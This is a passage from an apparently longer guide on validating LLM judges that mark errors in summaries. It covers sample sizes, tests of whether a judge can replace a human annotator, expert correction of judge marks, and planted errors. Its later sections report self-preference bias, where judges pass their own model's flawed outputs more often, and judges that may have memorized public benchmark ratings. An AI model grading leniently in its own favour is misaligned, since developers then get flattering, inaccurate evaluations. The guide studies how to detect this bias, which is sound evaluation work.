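p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 100, this gives 50% ± 9.8 points, or about 40% to 60%. Halving the width takes four times as many marks.

The formula treats every mark as independent, but marks in the same summary often share a cause, such as a name the judge got wrong. Suppose she samples five marks from each of 20 summaries, and rulings within a summary correlate at 0.2. The 100 marks then carry as much information as 56 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 37% to 63%. Taking one mark from each of 100 summaries avoids the problem. If she can't, she can estimate the interval by resampling whole summaries, much as Almaghout and colleagues resampled their data by source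 segment.

The formula also fails for perfect results. In a pilot check by Venkat and Anjali, two annotators agreed with an LLM's labels on all ten answers they examined, but the true agreement rate could still be as low as 69%. Similarly, if the judge raises no false alarms on 30 correct summaries, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 10%.

Comparing two judges takes more labels than checking one. Suppose one judge's marks are right 60% of the time and the other's 50%. With 100 marks from each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 24 points, so we can't be confident which judge is better. With about 190 from each, the interval around an observed ten-point gap would just exclude zero, but the observed gap will be smaller than that about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 390 marks from each judge.

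Testing both judges on the same planted errors takes fewer errors than testing them on separate sets. Suppose one judge finds 60% of the errors and the other 50%, with 15% found only by the better judge and 5% only by the worse one. About 155 planted errors then give the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. The reduction depends on the judges finding and missing mostly the same errors.

### Testing whether the judge could replace an annotator

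A judge doesn't have to agree perfectly with experts to be as useful as one more expert. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, test whether an LLM represents a group of annotators about as well as one of its own members does. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 texts. For three experts called Ann, Ben and Carla, who score summaries from 0 to 100, the test works like this:

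1. Leave out one expert, say Carla.
2. For each summary, measure how far Carla's score and the judge's score are from Ann's and Ben's. If Ann gives 80, Ben 70, Carla 40 and the judge 60, the root-mean-square distance is 35.4 for Carla and 15.8 for the judge, so the judge is closer.
3. Calculate the share of summaries on which the judge is at least as close as Carla, and the share on which Carla is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
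4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than Carla's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. Repeat this for Ann and Ben, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, which here means two of the three.

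Suppose the shares on 100 summaries are 60% for the judge and 55% for Carla. The judge wins, with a p-value of about 0.004. If the judge's share is instead 50% and Carla's is 60%, the judge is still within the allowance of 20 points, but the p-value is about 0.15, so 100 summaries aren't enough to establish a win. Because of the allowance, a judge can pass even if it is slightly worse than the experts.

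Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one LLM passed. On SummEval, none passed until the researchers added four worked examples to the prompt. When they tested each quality separately, the small Mistral-7B passed for consistency, although its overall correlation with the experts on SummEval was only 0.12. The experts had given 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency, and Mistral gave similarly high ratings. A judge that gives every summary a 5 could therefore look like a good replacement. The researchers also offer a version of the test that gives rare ratings more weight.

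The test is also unreliable when people disagree. If Ann gives a summary 90 and Ben gives it 30, nobody knows what score the judge should be close to, and chance largely decides whether it beats Carla. A good judge will often fail as a result. A mediocre judge can also pass, because careless annotators are easy to beat. Calderon and colleagues advise researchers to report human agreement alongside the result and, when it is low, to use an allowance below 0.1 and more texts. Agreement is often low in error annotation, even among professionals.

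*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor for datasets in which different people label different texts. The test repeatedly draws three human labels for each text, replaces one with the LLM's label and recalculates agreement. By default, the LLM passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, allowing for sampling error. For example, if the experts' alpha is 0.60, the alpha with the LLM included can fall no lower than 0.56.

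About 100 texts were often enough for the test. With each LLM using its best prompt, the LLMs passed in 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. In simulations, an LLM that answered at random sometimes passed, but only when human agreement was 0.1 or lower. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2.

Neither team tried its test on error spans. The developer could use either test for overall scores, or for a yes-or-no label such as whether a summary contains a major error. If she can afford only one expert, Calderon and colleagues suggest checking whether the judge or less expensive annotators come closer to the expert's judgments.

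### Why results from another task aren't enough

She may still need to do all this even though the judge has done well on translation. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 LLMs on 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-labelled items. The LLMs mostly received the original annotators' instructions and gave ratings or labels without marking errors. The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings for two of them. The last column shows how closely a single person's ratings matched those of the group.

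| Texts | GPT-4o | Mixtral-8x22B | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-to-German translations, WMT 2020 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Chinese-to-English translations, WMT 2020 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| News summaries, NewsRoom | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| News summaries, SummEval | 0.35 | 0.54 | – |
| Recipes | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Chat replies, TopicalChat | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Chat replies, PersonaChat | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

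GPT-4o reached 78% of the human figure on English-to-German translation and 95% on NewsRoom, but only 46% on TopicalChat and 36% on PersonaChat. Of the two models, the one with the better translation results was the worse one on SummEval. Which model is better differs even between the two sets of news summaries.

Bavaresco and colleagues conclude that developers should validate a judge against human judgements on the task they will use it for. Newer models would probably score higher on average than the ones they tested, but developers would still need to check them, because results varied so much between datasets and between qualities within a dataset. The LLMs also agreed with people less closely on machine-written text than on human-written text, which is a problem when the judge will be used to assess machine output.

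The choice of human annotators also matters. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had Qwen2.5-32B rate the SummEval summaries and compared its ratings with those of the experts and the crowd workers. The average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd workers. Each crowd worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the crowd workers weren't answering at random but were rating something different from what the experts rated.

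The raters' scores depended partly on the article being summarized and hardly at all on which system wrote the summary. The developer can therefore check whether human ratings differ between systems before using them to compare systems. If they don't, adding more raters of the same kind won't help.

Bavaresco and colleagues found the opposite across their datasets with graded ratings, where LLMs agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. So she can't assume which group the judge will agree with more. She should choose annotators whose opinions she needs, such as the newsletter's editors.

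### Having experts correct the judge's marks

Experts could save time by editing the judge's marks instead of starting with unmarked text. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tried this in *MQM Re-Annotation*, using Chinese-to-English and English-to-German news translations from WMT 2023. Professional translators reviewed their own earlier marks, a colleague's marks, and marks by two automatic systems, one of which was GEMBA-MQM with GPT-4. The translators didn't know where the marks came from.

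| | Own marks | A colleague's marks | Automatic marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 81–83% | 62–67% | 48% |
| Changed | 6–8% | 12–13% | 23–28% |
| Deleted | 10–11% | 21–25% | 25–29% |
| New marks for every 100 existing ones | 30–41 | 55–59 | 174–202 |

The translators deleted automatic error marks only slightly more often than they deleted a colleague's. The bigger difference was that the automatic systems had missed more errors. The translators also marked many additional errors when they reviewed their own annotations, so a second review is useful even without an LLM.

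Separate annotators agreed more when they reviewed human marks. In one comparison, character-level F1 rose from 0.31 to 0.36 for Chinese to English and from 0.32 to 0.39 for English to German. Starting from automatic marks also brought annotators closer to these reviewed labels in nearly every comparison. Annotating this way took 12% less time than starting from scratch for Chinese to English, but only 2% less for English to German.

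Experts may accept whatever the software has highlighted. To measure this, Riley and colleagues took one document per language pair and added artificial error marks to the human ones. They picked one or two words that none of three annotators had marked and labelled them as a major error in a random category. A careful reviewer should delete nearly all of these marks. The median reviewer left 8.8% of them unchanged for Chinese to English and 13.5% for English to German, but one reviewer kept 78.8%. An average over all reviewers would partly hide such a person, so the developer should check each reviewer separately. She can do this with little extra work by adding a few artificial marks to the blind rulings.

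Annotators who mark more errors with AI help aren't necessarily annotating more accurately. Almaghout and colleagues cite a study in which annotators using ESA marked 1.6 spans per segment with AI help and 0.5 without it. Some of the extra marks were probably real errors that people would have missed, but others may be AI suggestions that they accepted too readily.

All of this evidence comes from translation, and Riley and colleagues used only news and experienced professionals. It is unclear how well the method works for summaries or dialogue. The closest case is the propaganda corpus, where annotators reviewed other people's marks rather than a judge's. Reviewing a judge's marks may be harder on a summary than on a translation, because the expert has to search a long article to confirm that a claim is unsupported. Missing facts are a particular risk, since nothing on the screen points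 to them.

A judge's error marks, once corrected by experts, can be good training data or a good final evaluation, but they are a poor test of the judge because any of its errors that the experts overlook count in its favour. At least some experts should start with unmarked texts when testing the judge.

### Counting false alarms and misses

Texts without errors are hard to identify. On WMT's 2023 translations, which were often several paragraphs long, Almaghout and colleagues found that people hardly agreed on which ones contained no errors (F1 0.10). So when the judge marks an error in a supposedly correct summary, an expert should check the mark before the developer counts it as a false alarm. Similarly, the points TIGERScore deducted from reference texts could reflect either false alarms or real errors.

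She can accept fewer false alarms when real errors are rare. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, a 2026 report on AI tools for schools, warns that a false-alarm rate of just 1% can overwhelm reviewers in that case. Suppose 20 of 10,000 summaries contain a critical error. A judge that finds all 20 but also flags 1% of the others raises about 100 false alarms, so about five of every six flags are wrong.

Planted errors show what the judge misses, and the developer should report results by error type. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to lower its score for 321 of 528 errors planted in long answers. It missed 8 of 91 coherence errors but 82 of 100 spelling errors, so the overall miss rate of 61% depends on how many errors of each type the researchers planted.

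Someone has to check that the planted errors are real. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) had an LLM plant errors in scientific papers, then examined 40 of the errors and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. *Beyond Scores* (2026), which planted errors in summaries, reports that GPT-4o occasionally returned a summary unchanged because it was too short to contain a suitable target. A judge that correctly finds no error in such a summary would seem to have missed one.

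Planted errors may also be too easy to find. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested this on code for computer chips, with twelve LLMs reviewing the same designs. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. They also rejected about a fifth of the correct designs, whichever kind of bug the test used. One possible reason they missed fewer planted bugs is that a planted bug changes a single visible symbol, while a real one is in LLM-written code that looks right. Chip code is very different from prose, but a swapped date in a summary may stand out in the same way.

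*HalluPeer* (2026) provides some evidence for using planted errors. A detector trained only on planted errors found all 20 real errors in a set of 1,161 peer reviews. But it also flagged 22.1% of the reviews without errors, or about 250, so only about one flag in 14 was correct.

The developer can make planted errors more natural by changing the source instead of the text being judged. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes a method that picks a fact in a human-written answer and rewrites every passage in the source documents that mentions it. She could change "June" to "July" throughout the library article, which would make a summary with the original date wrong without adding any odd wording that gives the error away. To plant an omission, she can still delete a fact from a good summary.

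### Failures that agreement figures hide

An average over all texts can hide a judge's bias towards its own model's writing. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for this bias using questions with checkable answers, such as whether a text avoids commas. When an output failed a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it themselves. On medical conversations, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Combining judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

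In the medical conversations, questions about faults were more vulnerable than questions about good features. Error annotation uses only questions about faults, so it may be more vulnerable too. Pairwise comparison was even more vulnerable, so switching to it wouldn't solve the problem.

Hiding the models' names from a judge is worthwhile but not enough, because the judge may still respond to its own writing style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges did, and revealing who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that self-preference disappeared when judges assessed selections from a shared list, which carried no trace of writing style. But labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false.

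To check for this, the developer can plant similar errors in summaries by the judge's own model and by other models. If a GPT judge misses 30% of the planted errors in GPT's summaries and 15% in Claude's, she should run a judge from a third company on the same texts. If that judge shows the same gap, the errors in GPT's summaries were probably just harder to find. If it doesn't, the GPT judge is probably lenient towards GPT's summaries.

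Public test data can make a judge look better than it is. Calderon and colleagues warn that LLM training data may include SummEval and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations with human preferences. A judge that has memorized the published ratings can agree with them even if it can't assess a new summary. The developer's own sample avoids this problem if she uses recent outputs and keeps the labels offline.

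A judge can also rank systems well but mark errors poorly, as the LLM judges did in WMT's 2025 competition. This is more likely in a small test, because a judge that guesses will rank two systems correctly half the time, and even five systems give only ten pairs. A large gap between systems' scores isn't good evidence of accuracy either. In Narayanan's study, the 32B judge's ratings differed more between systems than the experts' ratings did, although the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.55. If the developer wants to use the marks to fix her summariser, the blind rulings and planted errors are more informative than the ranking.
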